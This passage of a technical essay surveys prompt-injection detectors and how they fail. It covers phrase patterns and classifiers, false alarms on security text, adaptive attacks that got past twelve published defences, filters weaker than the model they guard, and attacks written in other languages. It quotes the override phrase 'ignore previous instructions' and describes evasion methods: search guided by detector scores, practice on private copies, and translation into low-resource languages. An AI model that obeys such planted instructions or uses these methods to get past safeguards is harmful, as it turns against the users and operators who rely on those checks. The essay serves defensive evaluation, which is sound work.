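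The post also claims that filters placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch fully developed attacks like this one. This claim supports OpenAI's case for limiting what agents can do, but the post gives no detection rates to back it up. The comparison with lies doesn't depend on detection rates, because a false statement and a true one can have the same words.

### From phrases to a learned boundary

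Trained classifiers do get beyond fixed phrases. Ji, Li and Mao (2025), in *Detection Method for Prompt Injection*, describe the usual design, to which they add features from a synonym table. The software cuts the text into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. A neural network called an encoder then adjusts each vector in the light of the others, so that "ignore" gets different numbers in "ignore the rules" and "ignore the noise". The classifier averages the resulting vectors $o_1, \dots, o_n$ into one vector $v$ for the whole text. In the simplest version of the last step, it converts a weighted sum of the entries of $v$ into a score between 0 and 1:

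$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} o_i, \qquad r(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot v + b)}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$, the offset $b$ and usually the encoder until most labelled attacks score high and most harmless examples score low. The boundary between pass and block is the set of vectors whose score equals the threshold $\tau$. "Disregard" and "ignore" appear in similar contexts, so their vectors tend to be close together, and a classifier trained on attacks that use one word will often catch attacks that use the other.

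A classifier can learn a boundary without a neural network. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, March 2026) trained a linear classifier on fragments of three to five characters. The classifier adds the learned weights of the fragments present to a fixed offset and flags the text if the total is above zero. Suppose, with invented weights, that a fragment of "ignore" counts 0.9, one of "previous" 0.4 and one of "recipe" −0.5, with an offset of −0.6. "Ignore the previous recipe" then totals 0.2, so the classifier flags it.

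Corll compared three detectors on 248 attacks and 276 harmless texts that he had kept out of training. His 75 handwritten patterns caught 14.1% of the attacks and the linear classifier caught 96.0%. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2, Meta's neural classifier, caught 44.4%. The linear classifier wrongly flagged 31 of the harmless texts (11.2%), and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 14 (5.1%). The linear classifier had an advantage because the test covered the same four languages and eight attack types as its training data, while Corll ran Prompt Guard 2 as downloaded.

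A classifier's decision boundary depends on whatever separates the attacks from the harmless texts in its training set. If most of the attacks are in English and most of the harmless texts aren't, English itself becomes evidence of an attack. Weaker versions of Corll's classifier relied heavily on fragments of "secret", "password" and "confidential", which are also common in harmless text. His remedy, Mirror, pairs each group of attacks with harmless examples similar in language, format, topic and length. Models trained only on paired data averaged an F1 of 0.837 on an early test set, compared with 0.788 for models trained only on unpaired data.

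Liu found that the form of the training examples can matter more than the attacks in them. PIGuard's training data contains 53 of the 62 attack instructions in the InjecAgent benchmark, written as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 inside product names in a simulated shop's database, where a seller might hide them. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing a new one.

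A classifier that judges a text by its resemblance to labelled examples will tend to miss an attack written as a polite office email, because most polite business prose in its training data is harmless.

### Harmless text about attacks

Resemblance also produces the opposite error, over-blocking, in which a detector flags harmless text because it mentions attacks or shares words with them. Li and Liu (2024) built the NotInject benchmark in *InjecGuard* to measure this error. They compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary prompts to find trigger words, which are much more typical of attacks, then filtered the list with a language model and three human raters. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences around the remaining words, and people checked the results. The benchmark has 339 sentences, divided equally among those with one, two and three trigger words.

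The four open-source injection detectors that Li and Liu tested wrongly flagged more than 40% of these sentences. One gave the word "ignore" so much weight that it flagged a programmer's question about ignoring a warning in his code.

To reduce this, Li and Liu fed every token in the vocabulary to their trained classifier, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged tokens and added them to the training data. The resulting detector was InjecGuard, later renamed PIGuard.

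A detector that has been corrected for relying too much on certain words can still rely too much on format. When Liu removed the field names from a set of tool outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no loss of recall.

NotInject has since become easy for some systems. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the sentences with one or two trigger words and 2.65% of those with three. Granite flagged 1.77% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. Both are general safety filters, built mainly to find harmful subject matter. A filter that never flagged an injection would get a perfect score on NotInject, and Shire and Kim found that a small version of Llama Guard 3 caught only 42% of the injections in their main test.

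Other defences still react to trigger words. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), inserting one into a harmless prompt raised refusals by 40–50%, both in language models fine-tuned to resist attacks and in separate detectors. Inserting other words for comparison had no such effect.

Longer documents about security are even harder to classify correctly. Corll collected 2,386 harmless white papers, write-ups of hacking contests and test reports that quote or discuss attacks. The Mirror classifier flagged 51.9% of them at its default threshold and 12.3% at a much stricter one. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3%. (Corll also gives 2,386 as the size of an earlier test set that mixed attacks with harmless text, so one of the two counts may be a mistake.) These documents were chosen to be difficult, so the rates don't predict false alarms on ordinary traffic. But an assistant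 for a company's security staff would get a lot of traffic like this.

Corll attributes these errors to the difference between using a phrase and mentioning it. An attacker uses "ignore previous instructions" to give an order, while someone writing a training manual mentions it to warn readers. This resembles the case of the employer and the stranger, except that a manual usually has surrounding text that shows why the phrase is quoted, and a detector could in principle learn from that text.

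Adjusting the threshold doesn't seem to be enough. Shire and Kim took 872 harmless prompts about security, prompting and similar subjects from public collections. Their best classifier had an F1 above 0.98 on its ordinary test but flagged 31.4% of these prompts. In one training run, on a larger set that also included 600 prompts written to be difficult, 32.1% of the harmless prompts scored 0.9 or more and 62.8% scored 0.1 or less. Most of the false alarms therefore scored too high for a slightly higher threshold to remove them.

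Shire and Kim then tried every threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or above. None of their three trained detectors got below a 10% false-positive rate on the public prompts, and the lowest average was 22.6%. Training on additional harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts they had written for the purpose, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained. They didn't test whether training examples closer to the public prompts would work better.

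### PIGuard and Prompt Guard 2 in current tests

Liu's October 2026 comparison has the most recent figures for both detectors. AgentDojo consists of office, travel and banking tasks. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and BIPIA contains emails, tables and code questions.

| Measure | PIGuard | Prompt Guard 2, larger | Prompt Guard 2, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged, default threshold | 29.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
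| Harmless τ-bench outputs flagged, default threshold | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo injections caught at 1% false positives | 2.1% | 69.4% | 60.9% |
| τ-bench injections caught at 1% false positives | 52.7% | 57.9% | 60.8% |
| BIPIA injections caught at 1% false positives | 95.1% | 10.4% | 31.7% |

Prompt Guard 2 looks like the better choice for an agent, and PIGuard for text like BIPIA's. But PIGuard leads on BIPIA because its training data includes 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. Liu tested it on different attack strings, but they came from the same generator as the ones in the training data.

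Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, tested detectors inside a working agent based on GPT-4o-mini, which they attacked with fixed AgentDojo injections. The attack success rate was 59.6% without a defence and 56.1% with Prompt Guard 2. PIGuard cut it to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 65.8% to 44.5%. The weak result for Prompt Guard 2 seems to conflict with the 69.4% in the table. Part of the reason may be that the table uses a separate threshold for each detector, chosen to give 1% false alarms, and Prompt Guard 2's default threshold is stricter than that on most of these tests.

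In *LongPIBench* (2026), Prompt Guard 2 flagged between 41% and 95% of harmless long documents, including papers, résumés, emails and code files, depending on the task. It normally splits long inputs into segments and uses the highest score, so each additional segment adds another chance of a false alarm. That would explain at least some of the increase. Neither detector has a single recall or false-positive rate that a buyer could rely on.

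### Giving the detector the context

The thought experiment may seem to restrict the detector unfairly. The application has access to the sender's account, the user's request and the list of tools the model can call, and it could pass all of this to the detector. The detector would then compute $h(x, c)$, where $c$ is the context, and the employer's message and the stranger's would no longer be the same input.

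*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the user's request to tell harmful instructions from helpful ones. For example, a grammar tool might advise a writing assistant to simplify its sentences, an instruction that serves the user's task. The detector examines a language model's attention weights, which measure how strongly the model relates each incoming token to each token of the request. It uses these weights to sort inputs into three classes: instructions that conflict with the task, instructions that agree with it, and text without relevant instructions.

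On tool responses in its own benchmark, AlignSentinel had error rates of about 1% or less in all eight subject areas, while Prompt Guard 2 missed between 70% and 100% of the conflicting instructions. GPT-4o generated the examples for both training and testing, which probably made the test easier. On another group's benchmark, the better version of AlignSentinel made no errors on tool responses but missed 4% to 10% of user prompts that broke the operator's rules. The operator must be able to read the language model's internal attention values, so the method cannot be used with models available only as a remote service.

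Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik built a lighter detector, CAD, that judges each sentence separately. If $q$ is the user's request, $s$ the whole document and $s_{-j}$ the document without sentence $j$, CAD describes that sentence by two vectors joined together:

$$\phi(s_j) \quad \text{and} \quad \phi([q; s]) - \phi([q; s_{-j}]),$$

where $\phi$ turns text into a vector. The difference measures how much the sentence changes the request and document taken together. A sentence about wiring money should change a hotel review far more than a bank statement. CAD removes the sentences that its classifier flags and passes on the rest.

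In the same GPT-4o-mini agent, CAD cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 59.6% to zero on AgentDojo, and from 50.0% to 3.5% on a benchmark with longer tasks. It added almost no running time, but with it the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks, 57.6% instead of 65.8% on AgentDojo and 36.7% instead of 46.7% on the longer tasks. These attacks all used a template that openly addresses the model and claims to be important, so the result is little evidence of how CAD would handle messages like the office email.

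Other attempts to add the user's request have worked less well. At a 1% false positive rate, Liu's two judge models, which received the request along with each tool output, caught 54% to 78% of the injections in agents, fewer than the best dedicated classifiers caught. One judge caught 69% of one class of code attacks but only 1% of the injections that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu's prompt asked about actions, which may explain some of that gap.

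Liu also passed the request to Sheltron, a small classifier with an input field for it. With the request included, Sheltron was slightly better overall at ranking attacks above harmless outputs, but its recall at 1% false positives fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. On harmless τ-bench outputs, its false-alarm rate at the default threshold rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. The developers don't document this use of the field, and context helps a detector only if it has learned to use it, which Sheltron may not have.

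A request that leaves the decisions to the incoming text gives even a well-trained detector little help in spotting an attack. If the user says "deal with my invoices", the payment request in a fraudulent invoice matches the user's instruction. The prompt in OpenAI's test had the same weakness, since an email about employee records was relevant to it.

Knowing the sender would help more with the invoice, provided the application establishes the identity itself, because an attacker can write any name in the message. An attack can still come from a verified account if someone has stolen its password, or if it belongs to an honest colleague who forwards a hostile document. The exact action is often unknown until the model has processed the message, so any check on it has to come later than an input filter. Each addition also ties the detector more closely to one application and gives up some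 of the ease of deployment that made it attractive.

### Testing whether a text diverts a model

Known-answer detection, which sets a model a small exercise and checks the answer, avoids judging the words at all. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, explain the standard version. The detector draws a random string $k$, the secret key, and writes an instruction $s_k$ that tells a separate model $g$ to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows. It then applies the rule

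$$h(x) = 1 \text{ if } k \text{ is missing from } g(s_k \oplus x), \quad h(x) = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

If the text is an ordinary report, $g$ should return the key. If the text contains an injection and $g$ follows it, the key is missing from the output and the detector raises the alarm. The attacker can't include the key in the text because the detector draws it at random.

The method fails when $g$ resists an injection that the application's own model would follow, because $g$ then returns the key and the detector passes the attack. DataSentinel therefore fine-tunes $g$ to be easier to divert. Training alternates between two steps. The first searches for injections that still work on the application's model but let $g$ return the key. The second updates $g$ so that those injections divert it, while clean texts still produce the key. In tests by Liu and colleagues on nine known kinds of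 attack, DataSentinel flagged almost no clean inputs and missed at most 7% of the attacks. The standard version flagged up to 10% of clean inputs and missed up to 21% of attacks found by optimisation. Adaptive attackers, covered in the next section, are a harder test.

This approach could catch a politely worded injection that no phrase list covers, if the message diverts $g$ from its task. But the detector still gives the employer's sentence and the stranger's the same verdict, because it has no information about who sent them. Harmless instructions can also divert the model. Jia and colleagues found that DataSentinel flagged 46% and 48% of harmless tool responses in two of their eight subject areas, and 6% or less in the other six.

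DataSentinel is also weaker when the attacker's task is the same kind as the user's. In a spam filter, for example, a spammer only needs the wrong label and can try to get it by changing the data without adding an instruction, so $g$ may have no competing task to follow.

Long inputs cause false positives. In *LongPIBench*, DataSentinel flagged between 54% and 100% of the harmless documents, depending on the task, and the standard version flagged all of them. The detection model may fail to carry out a one-line task when many pages of text follow it, in which case a missing key is no longer evidence of an attack.

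## Whether a fixed detector can cover an open-ended set of attacks

Every detector described so far misses some attacks. Better training data can reduce the misses, but a familiar argument concludes that a determined attacker will get through anyway. It has four premises:

1. Indefinitely many inputs have the effect the attacker wants.
2. The detector is fixed at the moment the attacker chooses an input.
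3. The attacker can learn something about what the detector passes.
4. The detector has to pass nearly all harmless text.

If all four hold, a persistent attacker will usually find an input $x$ that passes the detector ($h(x) = 0$) and works on the model ($G(x) = 1$). The attacker needs only one such input, while the operator needs $h(x) = 1$ for every working attack that anyone sends.

### Infinitely many attacks and one short rule

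An unlimited number of possible attacks does not by itself rule out a fixed detector that catches them all. The pattern `ignore.*instructions`, in which `.*` stands for any run of characters, matches infinitely many strings, and a detector that flags everything catches every attack. Detection is hard because the detector has to distinguish attacks from harmless text.

Sometimes that line is simple. A form that accepts only a nine-digit order number can reject all prose, however it is worded. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a harder case, in which an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from a model and revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. The tests covered nine defence configurations and more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary application code,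 which examined each reply before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

There is no limit to the prompts that might get a secret out of a model, but a check on the reply doesn't have to recognise any of them, because it can search for the application's known secrets instead. This is a counterexample to the idea that a fixed check must always fail, but a narrow one, since checking replies for secrets wouldn't stop an assistant from sending an email nobody asked for.

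A prompt-injection detector has no such list to work from. Whether a sentence is an attack depends on what the model will act on and, for semantic attacks, on who sent it, and nobody has a complete rule for either. Working attacks also resemble harmless sentences, so widening the detector's coverage tends to make it block more harmless text. The argument therefore has to assume that no available rule separates attacks from ordinary text, which is a stronger premise than "there are infinitely many attacks". That premise is plausible for an email assistant but false for the order-number form.

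### One miss in a hundred

Suppose a detector misses 1% of attacks, and an attacker makes 200 independent tries. The chance that at least one gets past is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{200} \approx 0.87.$$

The attacker has an even chance of getting an attack past the detector after 69 tries. To keep that chance below 5% over all 200 tries, the operator would need a miss rate of about 0.026%, or one attack in 3,900. Few test sets contain enough attacks to measure a rate that low.

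An attack that evades the detector can still fail to make the model do what the attacker wants. In the email contest, the model called the email tool for 4% of the undetected messages. If the same share applied here, each try would succeed with probability 0.0004. The chance of at least one success would be about 8% in 200 tries and 55% in 2,000.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success regardless of earlier results, which is not true of real attacks. An attacker who learns from failures does better than the formula predicts, and one who keeps sending variants of a single bad idea does worse. If the detector always returns the same verdict on the same text, an attacker gains nothing by resending that text.

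The average miss rate also doesn't show how the misses are distributed. One detector might miss a random 1% of messages, while another misses every message aimed at one goal in a hundred and catches everything else. Both have 99% recall on a test set that covers the goals evenly. An attacker with a randomly assigned goal and 200 tries gets past the first detector 87% of the time and the second 1% of the time. An operator can't tell from recall which detector is in use, so someone has to attack it to find out.

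### Twelve defences and attackers who adapted

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did this for twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Three add protective wording to the prompt, three train the model to resist attacks, four are detectors, and two depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know, such as DataSentinel's secret key. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero.

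The team chose from four kinds of attack: optimisation using the model's internal gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search in which a language model proposes and revises candidates, and attacks written by people. The attack success rate was above 90% against most of the defences.

They tested the four detectors on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. The search had up to 800 tries per scenario. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the attacker's task, so these are success rates for the whole system and not evasion rates. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the results were:

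| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack template | Success of adaptive search | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Model Armor (Google) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The medians exclude scenarios in which the search never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues say the success rate against the first three detectors was above 90%, which is consistent with the table if two of its figures were rounded down.

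PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a detector. Some of its resistance therefore comes from flagging too much harmless text. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would still resist the attacks if someone tuned it to an acceptable false-positive rate.

With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, an operator who tested only the fixed template would have learned nothing about the detectors, because the template's success rate was 0% with or without one. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no detector, 75% with Prompt Guard and 49% with PIGuard.

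The search behind these rates received the detector's confidence score as well as its verdict after each try, which is more than most products would show. But attackers can download three of the four detectors (Model Armor is proprietary), so someone who guesses which one an application uses can practise on a private copy and see its scores.

People succeeded with less feedback than the automated search received. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them whether a defence was in place. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people because it compares many attackers with a single run of the program. Among participants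 who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%.

DataSentinel also failed, although its developers had kept searching for new attacks during training and trained it on them. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find inputs that diverted the application's model but still let the detector return the secret key. The application's model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. Nasr and colleagues tested only two kinds of text classification task, so the result doesn't give a general failure rate for DataSentinel. It does show that training against an adaptive attacker protects mainly against attackers like the one used in training.

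The data also show that real tries are far from independent. The search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 tries, well short of its limit, whereas a constant chance of success would have kept producing successes. Nasr and colleagues expect several separate runs to do better than one long one.

Among human attackers, a larger share of submissions succeeded with Prompt Guard in place than without it for five of the six models in that challenge. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share was 23.8% with the detector and 9.3% without. The detector is very unlikely to have helped the attackers. A likelier explanation is that the competition paid for the shortest successful attack, so people who had found one kept submitting shorter versions of it. Different people may also have attempted the two challenges. The share of submissions that succeed is a poor measure of a defence when attackers can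 reuse successful attacks.

### Stronger models and stronger attackers

The models in that study are now old, and their successors resist attacks much better. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that fixed attacks had largely stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025. Human-written attacks are also becoming less effective. When researchers replay attacks from a large public competition, fewer than 1% succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

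The Google DeepMind team built a stronger attacker to test whether this meant the problem was solved. Its sixteen language-model agents share what they learn and together make up to 320 tries per scenario. Each of the 100 scenarios has a harmless goal, such as logging a health reading during a request about tutoring, so the test measures whether the model obeys planted instructions rather than whether it recognises a crime. An attack succeeds only if the model calls the right tool with almost exactly the right details.

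With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the share of scenarios in which each model resisted was:

| Model under attack | Resisted 150 tries | Resisted all tries (up to 320) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

These results count against the word "usually" in the argument's conclusion, at least for the best model. The strongest attacker failed in two thirds of the scenarios, and none of the three Flash models, when used as attackers, beat Argon in any scenario within 150 tries. A persistent attacker's success depends on how capable the attacker is, and an operator can't assume that the attacker will keep using an older model.

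Kurakin and colleagues switched off the outside detectors in these tests, so the figures measure the models alone and can't replace the 2025 rates for detectors. In a smaller test they left Google's standard protections on. An attacker based on GLM-5.3 succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries, while a publicly available adaptive attack succeeded in 2 of 80. A developer who had used only the public tool would have reported an "adaptive" attack success rate of 2.5%, which would have been accurate but not very informative, since the GLM-5.3 attacker's rate was 7.5%.

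The table also allows a rough check of the repeated-attempt formula. If every try had the same chance of success in every scenario, a model that resisted 150 tries in a share $r$ of scenarios would resist 320 tries in a share $r^{320/150}$. For Gemini 3.8 Flash this predicts 10%, which matches the observed figure. For Gemini 3.7 Flash it predicts 8%, and the observed figure is 6%. For Argon it predicts 74%, compared with 66% observed, so the attacker seems to have become more effective as it went on, though with only 100 scenarios some of that gap could be chance. The formula fits better than expected, given that the agents were exchanging notes throughout.

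A fixed defence fails badly once the attacker can use what worked on one target against the next. In one comparison, the attacker started with no record of successful strategies and attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the attacker kept no record as it went, the model resisted 150 tries in 35% of scenarios. When the attacker recorded each success and used the record in later scenarios, the model did so in only 5%. An operator who counts only the tries made against one application will underestimate an attacker who has practised on others.

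The 2025 study is hard to replicate directly. As Kurakin and colleagues point out, most researchers don't release their adaptive attackers for fear of misuse, so others can't run the same attacker against a new defence. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, includes a procedure that starts from an injection on a page and revises it after each failure. Shared tools of this kind would at least let two developers compare results, although developers could also train their defences against a public attacker.

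### Updates, query limits and extra layers

An operator has ways to attack the premises themselves. The most obvious is to update the detector, so that it isn't fixed for long.

Updates close known gaps, as the second version of Protect AI's detector did with character changes. But Nasr and colleagues then beat that version in 90% of their scenarios. The update had dealt with one kind of disguise, and their adaptive search could use others. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, was similarly vulnerable. Its developers reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

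An update helps most if it arrives before the attacker has finished searching. The median number of tries to a first success against those detectors was 21 to 46, so an automated search probably takes less time than collecting new attacks, retraining and checking for false alarms. A later update can still shorten the time each successful attack keeps working, which matters against someone who wants to send the same message to thousands of people.

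Limiting what attackers can learn also helps. Argon's resistance was 87% at 150 tries and 66% at the full budget, so a limit of 150 tries would have prevented 21 of the 34 successes. Kurakin and colleagues also found that hiding a model's reasoning from attackers raised resistance by 2 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model.

A limit on attempts is hard to enforce. A support chatbot can close a customer's account after too many failed attempts, but the attacker can open another. An email assistant has no account to close, because anyone can send mail. However, the sender of a hostile email usually doesn't get the detector's verdict and sees only whether the assistant followed the email's instructions, so the attacker learns slowly unless they have set up a copy of the assistant to practise on.

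The most popular response is to add more detectors. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% of attacks get past both when their misses are independent, but the second detector adds nothing if it misses the same attacks as the first. Munirathinam argues for combining detectors that work in different ways, because the attacker then has to evade several unrelated signals with one piece of text. He also thinks that a detector that does 10% better on a fixed benchmark is typically no harder for an adaptive attacker to evade, so working on a second kind of signal should help more than refining the first.

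Evading two detectors can't be easier than evading one of them, but how much harder it is depends on whether text that evades one tends to evade the other. There is little evidence that detectors fail independently. In one small adaptive test, one classifier caught every attack, so the other layers added nothing. Three of the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested are the same type of small neural network, trained on similar mixtures of harmless prompts and known attacks, so they probably miss many of the same attacks.

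Nasr and colleagues conclude that stacking detectors doesn't fix the underlying weakness. They say their attacks still worked when they combined several guardrails, but their results table covers only one defence at a time, so the size of any benefit is unclear. Layering also increases false alarms. If five detectors each flag 1% of harmless inputs and their errors are independent, as the case for layering assumes, together they will flag 4.9%.

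*BrowseSafe++* tests overlap more directly. It gives detectors three different views of the same web page and counts the attacks they catch in all three views, in two, in one or in none. The views complement one another if detectors catch most attacks in only one or two of them, but an operator gains little from using all three if detectors catch most attacks in every view or in none.

A layer can also restrict actions instead of judging text. In some agent designs, the model commits to a plan before it reads any outside content, so an injected instruction can't add a step. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their tests because the attack would necessarily fail in most of their scenarios, and said they suit only a limited range of tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing controls on actions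 against attackers who know the rules. It treats the result under a strong, optimised attack as unknown, so it's too early to claim that such controls would survive one.

Nasr and colleagues still regard detectors as a limited but useful part of a defence because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. In their tests, the benefit seemed to vary a great deal between detectors. Against the fixed template, PIGuard cut the attack success rate from 30% to zero, while Prompt Guard cut it only to 26%.

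### A theorem about filters weaker than the model

All the failures described so far are failures of particular detectors. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result about filters that are much faster than the model they protect. The full statement also appears in the published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026).

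The theorem starts with any model $M$ and any source $S$ of innocent prompts, as long as those prompts are varied enough. It also takes a set of harmful requests $m$. It then asserts that another model $M'$ and another source of prompts $S'$ exist, with three properties:

- $M'$ behaves exactly like $M$ on almost all the innocent prompts from $S$.
- For every harmful request $m$, a prompt from $S'(m)$ makes $M'$ respond almost as $M$ would respond to $m$ itself.
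- No filter that runs much faster than $M'$ can tell the prompts from $S'(m)$ apart from the innocent ones.

In symbols, with $x$ drawn from $S$ and $x'$ from $S'(m)$, the last property is

$$\bigl|\Pr[h(x') = 1] - \Pr[h(x) = 1]\bigr| \le \delta$$

for every $m$ in the set and every filter $h$ whose running time grows more slowly than $t^{\varepsilon}$. Here $t$ is the time the original model may take per token, $\varepsilon$ is a constant between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ is a quantity that shrinks as the cryptography gets stronger. If $\varepsilon$ were one half, a model that takes a trillion steps would be out of reach for filters limited to well under a million.

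The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to set but take a fixed number of sequential steps to solve, however many processors the solver has. Cryptographers have candidates that have remained unbroken for decades, but nobody has proved that any of them is as hard as it seems.

The inequality means that a detector's recall on these prompts is almost equal to its false-positive rate. A filter that flags 1% of innocent prompts will flag about 1% of the harmful ones too. Recall also equalled the false-positive rate for the sentence that came from both an employer and a stranger, because the two inputs were identical. The harmful prompts here do differ from the innocent ones, but the filter doesn't have enough time to find the difference.

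The result is stronger than the informal argument in one way, because $M'$ and $S'$ are fixed first and the inequality then holds for every fast filter. The attacker therefore needs no feedback, and replacing one fast filter with another doesn't help. The attack still depends on the filter passing harmless text, since a filter that rejected everything would also block the harmful prompts.

The same order makes the theorem weaker in another way, because it proves only that *some* model like $M'$ exists. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) stress in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, that the theorem doesn't show that an arbitrary deployed model is open to jailbreaks. $M'$ is a new, malicious model built around $M$, so an operator who runs an honestly trained model can't conclude from the theorem that undetectable attacks on that model exist.

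Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones, citing the 2016 theft of over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts. As further support, they report experiments in which Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of 1,097 ordinary jailbreak prompts and ShieldGemma let through 79%. These results show that two small filters miss many familiar attacks, which could be true whether or not the theorem applies to any system in use.

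The theorem applies most directly to someone who gets a model from an untrusted source, can't inspect its internals, and hopes that a filter that takes little compute will guarantee safety. No amount of testing the filter would give that person the guarantee. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) says more broadly that the results should hold for any filter-based system. That claim omits the theorem's qualifier "there exists a model" and so turns a statement about what can't be guaranteed into a prediction about every product.

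The theorem also doesn't rule out filters as powerful as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald say so explicitly, though they add that such a filter would raise the same question of trust as the model, and that attackers might fool it in other ways. For weaker filters, the theorem compares rates of growth, $t$ against $t^{\varepsilon}$, and gives no threshold for two systems of fixed size, so a filter with a tenth of the model's computing budget may or may not be weak enough for the result to apply. Ball and colleagues note that Llama Guard 4, with about 12 billion parameters, is far smaller than the models it might protect, but the difference in size doesn't by itself show that the theorem applies.

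Ball and colleagues prove a companion result for filters on the model's output, which holds even for filters that run longer than the model. It applies when the harm in a reply is very hard to recognise, as with a business plan that does damage years later. They point out that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. The check that let no secret out in 15,000 attacks had a task much closer to that easy case, so its success doesn't contradict the theorem.

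## Attacks in other languages

Large language models can follow instructions in dozens of languages, but most attack detectors are trained mainly on English examples. An attacker can therefore write the attack in a language that the model handles better than the detector does.

### Patterns, classifiers and refusals

Someone might message a South African shop's support assistant in isiZulu and order it to reveal the operator's confidential instructions. The message could get through because of a gap in the pattern list, the classifier or the model itself.

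The pattern list may contain no isiZulu phrases, and character clean-up can't fix that. The operator can add patterns for each language, but each language adds more work. An isiZulu version of an English phrase family would need its own word lists, with several entries for each English word, because isiZulu words change form with their role in the sentence.

The classifier may have seen few attacks in isiZulu. Models trained on many languages tend to give similar vectors to translations of the same sentence, so some of what a classifier learns from English attacks carries over, but often not enough. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on Astroware AI's guard (a detector built mainly to find harmful requests), describes early tests in which the miss rate on translated harmful prompts was well above the English rate. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, attribute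 such failures to jailbreaks forming a separate cluster of vectors in each language. The boundary between attacks and harmless prompts is also more blurred in languages with little training data.

A detector that handles a language badly can also flag too many legitimate emails. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested general-purpose models on 170 legitimate emails and 9 phishing emails in English, then on the same emails in Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of the legitimate emails in English and an average of 24.1% in the other three languages. In Bangla its precision fell from 66.7% to 14.8%. With so few phishing emails, these figures imply that false alarms rose from 4 in English to 52 in Bangla. They also imply that the model caught eight of the nine phishing emails in English and all nine in Bangla, so recall alone would make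 it look better in Bangla.

The protected model's own refusals may also be weaker in isiZulu. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) sent 500 harmful prompts to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, without a filter, in English and in Russian, Chinese and Arabic translations. The model gave harmful answers to 2.8% of the English prompts and to between 7.2% and 42.8% of the translated ones, depending on the language and the translation software.

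Refusals matter mainly for jailbreaks. Resistance to injections would depend on whether the model has learned to ignore planted instructions in isiZulu as reliably as in English, which researchers have studied much less.

### The attacker chooses the language

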